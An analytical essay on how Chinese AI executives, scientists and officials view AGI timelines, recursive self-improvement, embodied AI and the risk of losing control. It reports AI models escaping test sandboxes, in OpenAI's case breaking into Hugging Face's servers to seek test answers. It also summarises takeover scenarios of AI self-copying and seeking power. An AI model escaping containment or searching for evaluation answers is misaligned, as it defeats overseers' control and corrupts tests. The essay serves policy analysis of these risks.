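The heads of China's leading AI companies often say that they want to build AGI, but they seldom say when. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) contrasts them with American executives, who give much shorter and firmer timelines. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and Sam Altman wants OpenAI's AI to build its own successor by 2028, as Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Among Chinese speakers, DeepSeek's founder comes closest to giving a date for AGI, in remarks quoted by Asia Business Daily in *Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*. Other predictions are about jobs or methods, such as a Xiaomi developer's prediction in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). The table also includes two remarks from a 2025 ChinaTalk article.

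| Speaker | When | Statement | What it predicts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | 2024 | AGI may take 2, 5 or 10 years, but will come within our lifetime | A date | Asia Business Daily |
| A senior DeepSeek researcher | 2025 | AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years | A date for jobs | Chan |
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | March 2026 | "Self-evolution" will be the biggest trend in AI over the next year | A date for a method | Chow |
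| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | AI will pass through AGI to superintelligence and improve itself | A route | Chan |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | By early 2026 | AGI must handle images and sound as well as text | A route | Qian |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | Shortly before its share listing | A model with "hands and feet" will learn from the results of its actions | A route | Qian |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | By early 2025 | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | An ambition | ChinaTalk |
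| Robin Li, Baidu | By early 2025 | The best AI is far from AGI, and nobody knows how to get there | A doubt | ChinaTalk |

Liang's range is wide enough to fit almost any arrival date before the mid-2030s. Yang gave his ten-year figure to explain what he thinks is worth working on, not as a forecast.

The speakers also set different standards for AGI. Wu has described it as AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, sets a much higher standard in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. It describes AGI as the sum of all human intelligence and says AGI should eventually produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Alibaba could therefore announce AGI years before Zhipu agreed that it had arrived.

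Chan thinks dates are scarce partly because many people in China doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI. Chinese companies may also see less need for a date if they expect to catch up with whoever gets there first, since they would mainly need to know what the leader is doing. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued in January 2026 that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. He was speaking at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing.

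In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, Asian respondents expected human-level AI much sooner than North Americans did. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered Asia as a whole, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese engineers expect now. But it is evidence against the idea that Asian researchers have long been reluctant to name early dates, or are by nature too practical to believe in AGI. A new survey with enough respondents working in China would be better evidence than founders' speeches, because founders usually have a commercial interest in what they say.

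### Eddie Wu's three stages

On 24 September 2025, at Alibaba's cloud computing conference in Hangzhou, the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭), gave the most detailed Chinese account of the path to superintelligence. He described three stages, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. In the first, AI learns from the text people have put online. In the second, which he said had already begun, it uses tools and carries out tasks for people. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses humans.

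Wu set two conditions for the third stage. First, AI needs raw data from the physical world, because most of what it now learns about that world is second-hand. For example, a carmaker planning next year's model relies on customer surveys, but an AI with access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. Second, AI must learn by itself, which Wu says includes building its own training infrastructure and upgrading its own architecture. After that, he expects technological progress to accelerate beyond imagination.

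Wu gives no year for AGI or superintelligence in the speech. His only long-range forecast with a date is that Alibaba's data centres will use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He seems surer that AGI will come than when. In the English transcript he calls it "inevitable" as his own view, but in the Chinese that Chan quotes, he says AGI has become a certainty in the eyes of the industry (在行业看来).

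His stages are also rather loosely defined. When he repeated them in Wuzhen that November, he now described the second stage as AGI, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost. Since Wu had said in September that the second stage was already under way, a listener could have concluded that AGI had arrived.

Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, calls Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously preached superintelligence. She had seen a "faith gap" in China, where people in technology constantly talked about AGI but did not believe in it. She also says big companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when regulators stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate from listing its shares after Jack Ma gave a defiant speech. Wu's speech showed at least that companies could safely talk about such visions again.

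It also helped Alibaba's business. Jordan Schneider, who introduced Afra's column, thought Wu was sincere but that Alibaba's share price was the better explanation. The shares rose on the growth of the company's cloud business and its promise to spend 380 billion yuan on AI infrastructure over three years. Wu also predicted that the world would have room for only five or six giant AI clouds, and Alibaba wants to own one of them.

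### Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors online for four hours, and in late July a transcript spread across the Chinese internet. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected answers, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. The gist is well supported, though individual phrases may be wrong. A month after the meeting, and before the leak, a source told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at the meeting (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*). After the leak, state-owned Yicai reported the transcript as news, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended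 its next fundraising round days after the remarks went viral.

An investor asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, without a critical point. Liang agreed that there was no critical point but called the process "non-linear", because AI can speed up AI research, so progress may accelerate later. He saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do.

He wants to start with continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training. He said nobody in the world had found a method that worked, but that general intelligence would be easy once someone did. DeepSeek already wants each model to help its own staff build the next one, and cares less at first whether anyone else finds it useful. In ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he dismisses world models, which simulate how the physical world behaves, as "irrelevant" to higher intelligence. He puts robotics last, and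 expects AI that can improve itself to solve it.

This is close to the American theory of recursive self-improvement, but Liang gave no date. He also said that people still do much of the work by hand, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data. ChinaTalk's writers thought he did not sound like a man racing against time.

### General intelligence through robots

Many senior Chinese scientists take a different view from Liang and expect general intelligence to develop through machines that act in the physical world. Qian pieces the route together from statements by founders, professors and the heads of state-backed laboratories:

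1. Developers build a model that handles language, images and other inputs together.
2. They give it a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a scene much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. They connect it to a robot, so that it can act on its predictions.
4. The robot observes the result, and the model learns from any difference between what it expected and what happened. Then it tries again.

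A robot that expects its grip on a wet glass to hold might learn something about water when the glass slips. Supporters of this approach think such lessons are hard to get from text, which contains only what people have written down. Zhang Bo (张钹) of Tsinghua University, who has worked on embodied AI since the 1980s, argues that genuine intelligence needs perception, action and thought together. In his sequence, AI interacts first with people through language, then with a virtual world as software agents, and finally with the physical world. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory also puts embodiment last.

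Local governments and companies support this route, as well as professors. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise tasks, often with people steering them remotely. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, has released a "universal brain" for robots that it presents as a step towards AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who hope that AGI will emerge from using AI throughout a city and feeding the results back into the systems.

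A software loop can run much faster than one that depends on robots. A company can copy a coding agent thousands of times and test many changes at once, but a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a glass falling. Robots can share what they learn, which would help a country that has many of them, but each attempt still happens in real time.

The two loops also improve different things. An AI that does AI research can get better at designing AI, but a robot that learns to hold wet glasses gets better at holding glasses and perhaps at understanding liquids, not at designing robots. The embodied loop could therefore run for decades without an intelligence explosion. Wu avoids this limit by having AI redesign its own architecture in his last stage, which adds the American loop to the Chinese one.

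Wu's speech also contains an argument that robots need not come first. He observed that AI had progressed fastest in writing, mathematics and coding, where people have already written down the relevant knowledge. AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding, so AI might become good at it before any robot can run a kitchen.

### Zhipu and the smallest loop

Zhipu made recursive self-improvement part of its official plans in the second half of 2026. In July it announced a "Touch High" plan whose aims include "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by working against each other, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. In its results announcement at the end of August, Zhipu called recursive self-improvement "not a distant concept" and said that its early form had appeared in the first half of the year.

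It describes three parts of training that AI is starting to take over:

- Data. One model writes solutions, and another checks and tests them before they go into training.
- Environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. AI agents turn work that would take senior engineers several days into exercises with automatic marking.
- Infrastructure, the software that trains and runs the models.

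The infrastructure work has the clearest results. An agent running on GLM-5.3, Zhipu's strongest model, helped engineers tune the system that serves a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI") reports that throughput tripled within two weeks. In one case, the agent found code that repeated the same calculation four times, and made it run 1.71 times as fast.

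Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's founder, said the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. He said the agent more often got stuck because it could not identify why a change had made things worse, and rarely because it couldn't write code. A full test took hours and showed only that performance had dropped, so the engineers built quick, local checks that showed the agent where the fault was. People still set the goals, build those checks and review every risky change.

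Tripling a system's speed is a large engineering gain, but it makes a model cheaper to run without making it more intelligent. An intelligence explosion would require each improved model to make the next improvement larger or faster, and a single round of improvement can't show that. The work on data and practice tasks is more relevant because it changes what the next model learns, though Zhipu admits that people still do a considerable part of it.

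ifeng reports that Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and assigned 60 per cent of it, about 20 billion yuan (3 billion dollars), to recursive self-improvement. The company lost 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year. A commitment of this size is better evidence of its expectations than a speech, because founders sometimes exaggerate to raise money. In November, Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned about the risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

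In September, 35 Chinese researchers published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The researchers came from leading universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). At the highest level, AI would govern its own improvement without human help.

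Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories now talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement, but he didn't name Tencent or any other company in that remark. Yao Shunyu's remarks at AGI-Next were about catching up, so they don't show that Tencent has adopted Zhipu's plan.

### Chips, factories and products

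Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, attributes the two routes to each country's resources. The United States has plenty of advanced chips, so its laboratories bet on software that improves quickly with more computing power. China is short of chips but strong in manufacturing, so its scientists have an incentive to believe that intelligence needs robots and physical data. A slow route would also give China time to make better chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage, government policy and sincere belief probably developed together.

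Her explanation fits the general pattern but not several important cases. Zhang Bo took up embodied AI about four decades before Washington restricted China's chip supply, so the shortage can't have given him the idea, although it may have won him allies. DeepSeek has fewer chips than its American rivals but still puts software first and robots last. On the American side, Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs are building world models, even though American companies have far more computing power.

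The shortage of good chips encouraged software self-improvement at Zhipu. Chinese chips have too little memory for the company's most demanding uses, so it used the agent to get more out of them. Such shortages can lead a company to look for an approach that needs less computing power, or for an AI that wastes less of it.

Qian gives two counterexamples herself. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced in September 2025 that its system fed records of its agents' work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither used the term recursive self-improvement. She concludes that foreigners who search Chinese documents for American vocabulary will miss what the laboratories are doing, because they have no reason to use it. That was a useful warning,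 but by September Zhipu did have a reason, since it was raising money for recursive self-improvement.

The explanation fits companies better than countries. Wu, who sells cloud computing, foresees a world full of agents running in the cloud. Zhipu earned 86.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from selling online access to its models, mostly for coding, which it treats as the way to general intelligence. One exception is Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, but whose developer Luo Fuli predicted "self-evolution", a software method.

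### Advisers with other priorities

Advisers who play down AGI usually question its importance rather than its date. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for China's AI development strategy, says that bringing AI to everyone matters more to the country than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical problems with an American interest in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Both could hold these views and still expect AGI by 2030. Of the doubters Qian and ChinaTalk quote, only Baidu's Robin Li says plainly that AGI is far away.

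Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, also describes Chinese researchers as more interested in useful applications than in timelines and self-improvement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Zhipu's later announcements make this description harder to apply to the leading companies.

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, understands AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian thinks advisers like him have influenced policy, because the technologies listed before the AGI clause in the 2026 Five-Year Plan match a combination that scientists had been proposing for at least a year. She also notes that the plan mentions AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", which suggests that its drafters meant more by AGI than a versatile chatbot.

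### Whether China is "AGI-pilled"

In 2025, an anonymous writer for ChinaTalk set out the arguments over whether China is racing to AGI as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic.

The Believer points out that the Politburo called in 2023 for the development of 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Skeptic replies that People's Daily soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, unlike specialised AI. But the same article, which Chan quotes, also calls it "strong AI" that reasons in a human-like way and solves new problems creatively. That description is closer to AGI than the Skeptic allows, although the article says the technology is at an early stage.

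The Skeptic has better evidence on spending. When the industry ministry funded AGI projects, it asked for data centres with only 1,024 advanced chips and listed AGI next to the metaverse. No big Chinese AI start-up was worth more than 3.3 billion dollars, except perhaps DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. The Skeptic argues that China had enough chips for several clusters of 100,000 but had scattered them because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. The Believer answers that American export controls caused the shortage and that DeepSeek had begun to change investors' minds.

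ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It said this would change if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and talk differently about AGI.

In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* sided with the Skeptic, calling the story of a shared race powerful but misleading. Wu gave his speech in Hangzhou ten days later. CSET agrees that China is ahead in putting AI to use and that American companies concentrate too narrowly on language models, but it disputes the conclusion that China has lost interest in AGI, because the state supports several routes at once, including brain-inspired and embodied AI.

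The Wire China's headline and CSET's argument are compatible, since a government can fund AGI research for decades without hurrying. A drawback of CSET's broad view of AGI research is that almost any Chinese AI policy could count as pursuing AGI if deploying AI across a city does.

The Skeptic's argument about money now looks weakest. In 2026 DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (more than 7 billion dollars) in its first outside round, and Zhipu's September fundraising included an amount for self-improvement almost as large as the highest known start-up valuation in the 2025 debate. The argument about chips is weaker too, now that Zhipu runs its models on more than 100,000 chips. But running a model is easier than training one. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the July conference in Shanghai, reports that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign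 ones. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

The companies have moved towards the Believer's position since 2025, but the government has moved much less, and the only sign of a shift may be one clause in a Five-Year Plan. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that AI had become by far the technology Beijing cares about most, but that the leadership doesn't treat each new result as a sign of whether AGI is close. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious".

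### Whether China woke up in mid-2026

*AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese state would take over AI research in mid-2026. Its forecasters saw no sign of this, and the evidence from DeepSeek and Zhipu supports their assessment.

DeepSeek is the best test, since it would be an obvious company to nationalise. Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into its 2026 fundraising round, the largest share, and kept control, although many people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. He told investors that the government would not give him a cent. He also planned to keep releasing DeepSeek's best models openly, which a state that regarded them as a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow. At the Shanghai conference in July, heads of laboratories said they had faced no official pressure to close their models, but Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced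 ones.

In February 2026 Chan proposed three signs of a state-led rush: Beijing importing as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, centralising computing power and favouring closed models. He saw none of them at the time. Centralised computing is the most useful sign because the other two could be absent even if Beijing expected AGI. A government that expected AGI in ten years might refuse American chips so that its own industry could grow, and a country that is behind may give its models away to win users whatever it believes about AGI.

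Huawei's allocation of its chips is also evidence against the existence of a national project. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Huawei set aside 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies.

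## What Chinese scientists and officials say about losing control of AI

When Tang Jie called self-improvement a critical path to AGI, he also warned about what it could do to human oversight. Chinese scientists have discussed such dangers in public since at least 2015, though many Americans assume they have not. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, told a congressional hearing he suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. He was less concerned about dangerous American AI than about Americans worrying too much about it.

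Karson Elmgren, who quotes Mahnken in Logogram, calls the assumption that China has no such conversation "quite silly". His essay sets out the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, then criticises them in what he calls the role of a frank friend. He thinks all three are broadly right that the dangers exist but sometimes vague about the details, as if nobody had challenged their arguments.

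### Huang Tiejun: a superbrain around 2045

In 2015 Huang wrote that there was no fundamental obstacle to building a "superbrain", a machine that equals or surpasses the human brain. He argued that electronic parts outperform neurons and that machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people but admitted that it might turn out to be a devil.

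A paper he wrote with six colleagues in 2021 is more specific about what could go wrong. It gives three sources of danger in AGI: people can't see how the model works, its algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and its "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. The remedies are research into how AI systems work, alignment and control, and common standards for design, training, data and security. Western researchers divide up the problem in much the same way, but Elmgren finds parts of the paper confused:

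- The paper recommends basing AGI on meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, partly because this would make the model easier to interpret. Elmgren thinks it might be harder, since a single general mechanism could be more abstract than several specialised ones.
- Evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and keep the best, first appear as a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. A little later the same method is extremely difficult, and only copying a whole human brain in software would work.
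- "Consciousness" in one passage seems to mean the human ability to learn quickly from a few examples, which AGI should develop. In another, it is what allows AGI to evade human control.

The last confusion is the most serious, because an engineer who followed the paper's advice would try to build something the paper also lists as a danger.

Huang has supported both slowing down and speeding up. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. Two years later he claimed that the letter was why GPT-5 had still not come out. Elmgren considers this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, Huang said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer is a stronger shield. Elmgren responds that a pause may not weaken existing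 AI, but it does interrupt work on making AI more powerful.

Huang's timeline may partly explain his advice. From 2015 to 2024, he consistently expected AGI in about 2045, which would leave two decades to build defenses. The same advice would be far riskier if AGI arrived when Aschenbrenner expects it.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou's main worry is that work on capabilities has advanced faster than work on safety. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The law is a good slogan but a poor way to measure progress, because neither quantity has an agreed unit and stretching one axis would put almost any laboratory on the line. Elmgren points out that METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before.

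The paper that introduced the law also sorts safety techniques into three layers, loosely following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation":

1. Approximate alignment, which includes basic methods such as training a model on examples of good answers.
2. Intervention, which lets people inspect and adjust the system more precisely.
3. Reflection, in which the system examines its own actions, predicts their consequences and keeps refining its understanding of human values.

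Elmgren doubts that the framework's sorting of techniques into layers makes sense. It puts machine unlearning, which often means fine-tuning a model to avoid unwanted behaviour, in the first layer and learning from human feedback in the second, although the two are not very different. Some entries, such as reliably overseeing a system more capable than its overseers, are research goals that still lack a mature technique. He concludes that the framework points to useful research but doesn't explain how to make AGI safe.

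Zhou has since called for a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", with safety built in from the start. His laboratory's SafeWork-R1 model is supposed to be an example. But its developers trained it on examples of worked reasoning and then rewarded it for answers a computer can check, which is close to how other laboratories train their best models. Safety by design would normally require a different architecture, or at least some mathematical guarantee about the model's behaviour.

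### Zhang Bo: control already lost

Zhang Bo says people have already lost control of AI, by which he means that neural networks fail unpredictably and can't explain themselves. In 2022 he told a conference in Wuzhen that researchers used to expect to lose control of robots only when robots neared human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was already worried about deepfake fraud, but he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

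His technical remedy is a "third generation" of AI that would combine the first two. The first generation followed rules written by people, which made it rigid. The second learns from data, which makes it more capable but harder to control. For accidents, he also recommends thorough testing, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. For deliberate misuse, he wants legal penalties and public scrutiny.

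Zhang has also warned that if machines become more intelligent than people, people will lose control of them, and that the consequences could be catastrophic if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Elmgren takes this to mean an AI that has stable long-term goals, understands its own situation and can plan, which is a more useful definition than Zhang's. He otherwise criticizes Zhang less than the other two.

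Zhang wants AI that people can control, but he also says an intelligent machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative" and therefore cannot obey completely. If he is right, the third generation can solve only part of the problem, and restricting the most capable machines, which he also supports, becomes much more important.

### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan

Zeng Yi speaks about extinction more directly than the other scientists. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, because humans had not yet found a way to stop it exploiting their weaknesses. Guancha put the sentence in its headline and the article also ran on Sina, which shows that Chinese editors do not remove every mention of human extinction.

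Zeng thinks people may give up control before anyone takes it from them. He told the forum that nobody would ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never use AI to make their decisions. He thinks the loss of control could begin with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. He said the moment for losing control comes once people want to hand over their responsibility.

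Zeng's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. People rely on aircraft autopilots and medicines without mathematical certainty that they are safe. Zeng would need to show that AI's mistakes are harder to notice or reverse. That may well be the case for a superintelligence, but it isn't obviously so for an agent that books train tickets. His rule would also be hard to combine with the AI+ plan, which aims to put AI into most of the economy within a few years.

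In the People's Daily interview, he distinguished more carefully between superintelligence and other AI risks. According to the excerpts in China Daily, he said developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing its defences and testing it again, but no one knows how to align superintelligence. He added that developers should not weaken safeguards out of concern that the safeguards make a model less capable.

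Xue Lan, a public policy specialist at Tsinghua University, joined Zeng on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026. He is closer to government than the others, and chairs the expert committee that wrote in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, two years before Xi adopted the phrase. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper in the journal Science with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that warned of an irreversible loss of control. In its scenario, an AI with the wrong goals wins people's trust, acquires money and influence, and copies itself to servers around the world. The paper calls for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their development. Xue was one of 25 authors, so the paper doesn't show which parts matter most to him, but by signing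 it, a senior adviser to the Chinese government publicly supported governments being able to halt development of the most capable systems.

### From a scenario to rules for agents

The Cyberspace Administration oversaw the first Chinese AI safety framework to describe a future loss of control, published in September 2024. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares this with the expanded version of September 2025, in which AI first makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then starts to gather resources and power. The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According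 to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

A sudden leap in capability would leave regulators without warning. Regulators who expect gradual progress can test each new model and tighten the rules as problems appear, but if a model might improve enormously between two tests, they have to restrict it before anything has gone wrong. The framework is guidance, however, and Chinese developers face much firmer requirements about what their chatbots say.

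China's national emergency response plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials must prepare for, along with epidemics and cyberattacks. AI is now part of a system in which ministries and local governments write and rehearse their own emergency plans. This doesn't mean officials expect AI to escape, since an AI incident could just as well be a data leak or a panic caused by a fake video. An emergency plan also assumes that the authorities can still act, for example by quickly shutting down a faulty hospital system. A provincial emergency office couldn't shut down an AI that had copied itself to servers in several countries.

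The most practical Chinese rules concern agents. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned training data. This could be an agent deleting the wrong files, which is a much smaller event than the loss of control described in the framework. But a developer who can't stop that agent couldn't stop a more capable one, so the two problems share some remedies.

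The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire third parties for safety assessments. Anthropic has proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not.

### The OpenAI escape as seen from Beijing

In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI gave Chinese commentators a real case to debate. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had loosened the safety restrictions but barred the models from direct internet access. The models escaped through a security flaw, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it.

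Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) retells this in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. He compares the models to a student who walks out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He says they had no ill will and were only pursuing one goal too single-mindedly. He illustrates the danger with philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the whole Earth to do it.

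Zhong writes that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, its behavior as a whole may be unsafe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. The Cyberspace Administration's main tests check a model's answers to questions, so by Zhong's reasoning, a model could pass all of them and still break into a server.

Zhong presents a range of opinion, including Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong thinks the risk is real but firmly rejects giving up the development or use of AI. He criticises Europe for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation, and the United States for leaving too much to the market, which he says the OpenAI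 escape proves.

Two weeks later, Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲, 2026) drew a more patriotic lesson in People's Daily. His commentary, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering AI, this thousand-li horse"), notes that Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards hindered them. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model they ran on their own machines. Meng concludes that open models help make AI safer because more people can look for hidden faults.

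Meng gives a good example of open models helping defenders, but attackers can also use these models and remove their safeguards. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the restrictions of a test environment, this one run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Zhong's explanation of the American case, that a capable system was pursuing a single goal with many tools, would predict this, but his criticism of American policy would not.

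### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace (中国网信), a Cyberspace Administration outlet. His first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could undermine social stability, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). His second was cyberthreats, including AI that makes it easier to collect sensitive personal data. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not mention human extinction, although Americans were arguing at the time about whether AI would cause it.

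In all these cases the danger comes from people, many of them presumably foreign, using AI that does what they want. Chen's general remedy, comprehensively strengthening AI security, therefore mostly means defending China against enemies, and aligning a superintelligence would contribute little to it.

*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) introduces a French translation of the essay for the magazine Le Grand Continent. Halter thinks the Party worries mainly about losing control of the political process, and notes that American AI executives voice alarm publicly while their Chinese counterparts are discreet. The News International interpreted the essay in much the same way.

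Chen's essay is good evidence of what the Ministry of State Security worries about, but weaker evidence of what "Beijing" fears, which is what Thorbecke uses it to show. The ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the political system, so its head would probably put political stability first in an essay about almost any technology. The Cyberspace Administration, whose outlet carried the essay, had already published a framework in which AI itself seeks power. A Party worried about keeping power also has good reason to worry about such an AI, since the Party would be its first obstacle.

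### The November warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published an article that, according to jacquesthibs, warns that AI in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more sceptical reader could treat it as the journal's own view, and jacquesthibs notes that the article does not call for a slowdown.

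Sheehan's judgement looks sound when one compares the article with what the Party's theoretical press had printed in the preceding months:

- In June Yang Jianlei wrote in Hongqi Wengao, Qiushi's sister journal, that AI is a production tool and that people should stop describing it as a quasi-person.
- In mid-July Wen Ping (文平, 2026), a pen name for commentaries, published an article in Qiushi called *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a human tool").
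- A few days later Qiushi's website commentator (求是网评论员, 2026) listed the risks of AI as biased algorithms, narrow information feeds, misuse of data and a wider development gap. The article, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let AI, this thousand-li horse, run both fast and steadily"), does not mention loss of control.
- On 24 July Zhong discussed a threat to human survival, but attributed the idea to Elon Musk.

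A tool has no goals of its own, so the November article differs from the first two texts in substance as well as tone. It also makes a claim in the Party's leading journal that Zhong had only attributed to a foreign businessman.

The 2025 framework had already described AI suddenly becoming much more intelligent and then trying to gain power, and the commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned human survival. But the framework was a technical document read mainly by specialists. The November article presented the scenario in a journal that Party officials across the country study, so officials who had not read the framework could now assume that the subject was respectable.

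Later coverage gives the sceptics some support. On 1 December People's Daily printed *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the construction of a safe and controllable system for AI development") by Zhang Hongshi (张洪石, 2026), the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang quotes Xi's July speech at length but mentions neither an intelligence explosion nor human survival. He lists loss of control alongside malicious misuse as a cause of public safety and ethical problems, and proposes many administrative remedies. He wants high-risk systems to have close monitoring, audit trails and people who can step in when the machine fails, and he wants the authorities to hold regular emergency drills. If the November article had set a new official line, a provincial academic writing in People's Daily two weeks later would probably have repeated it. But this is only one article, and a new line might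 take longer to spread.

The absence of a call for a slowdown is a weaker objection. China's foreign ministry had already rejected American appeals to slow down, so a Party journal could hardly have endorsed one in November. Many people who take the danger seriously also oppose slowing down, as Huang does with his metaphor of the spear and shield. The website commentator wrote in July that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. An official could believe in the intelligence explosion and still agree with that.

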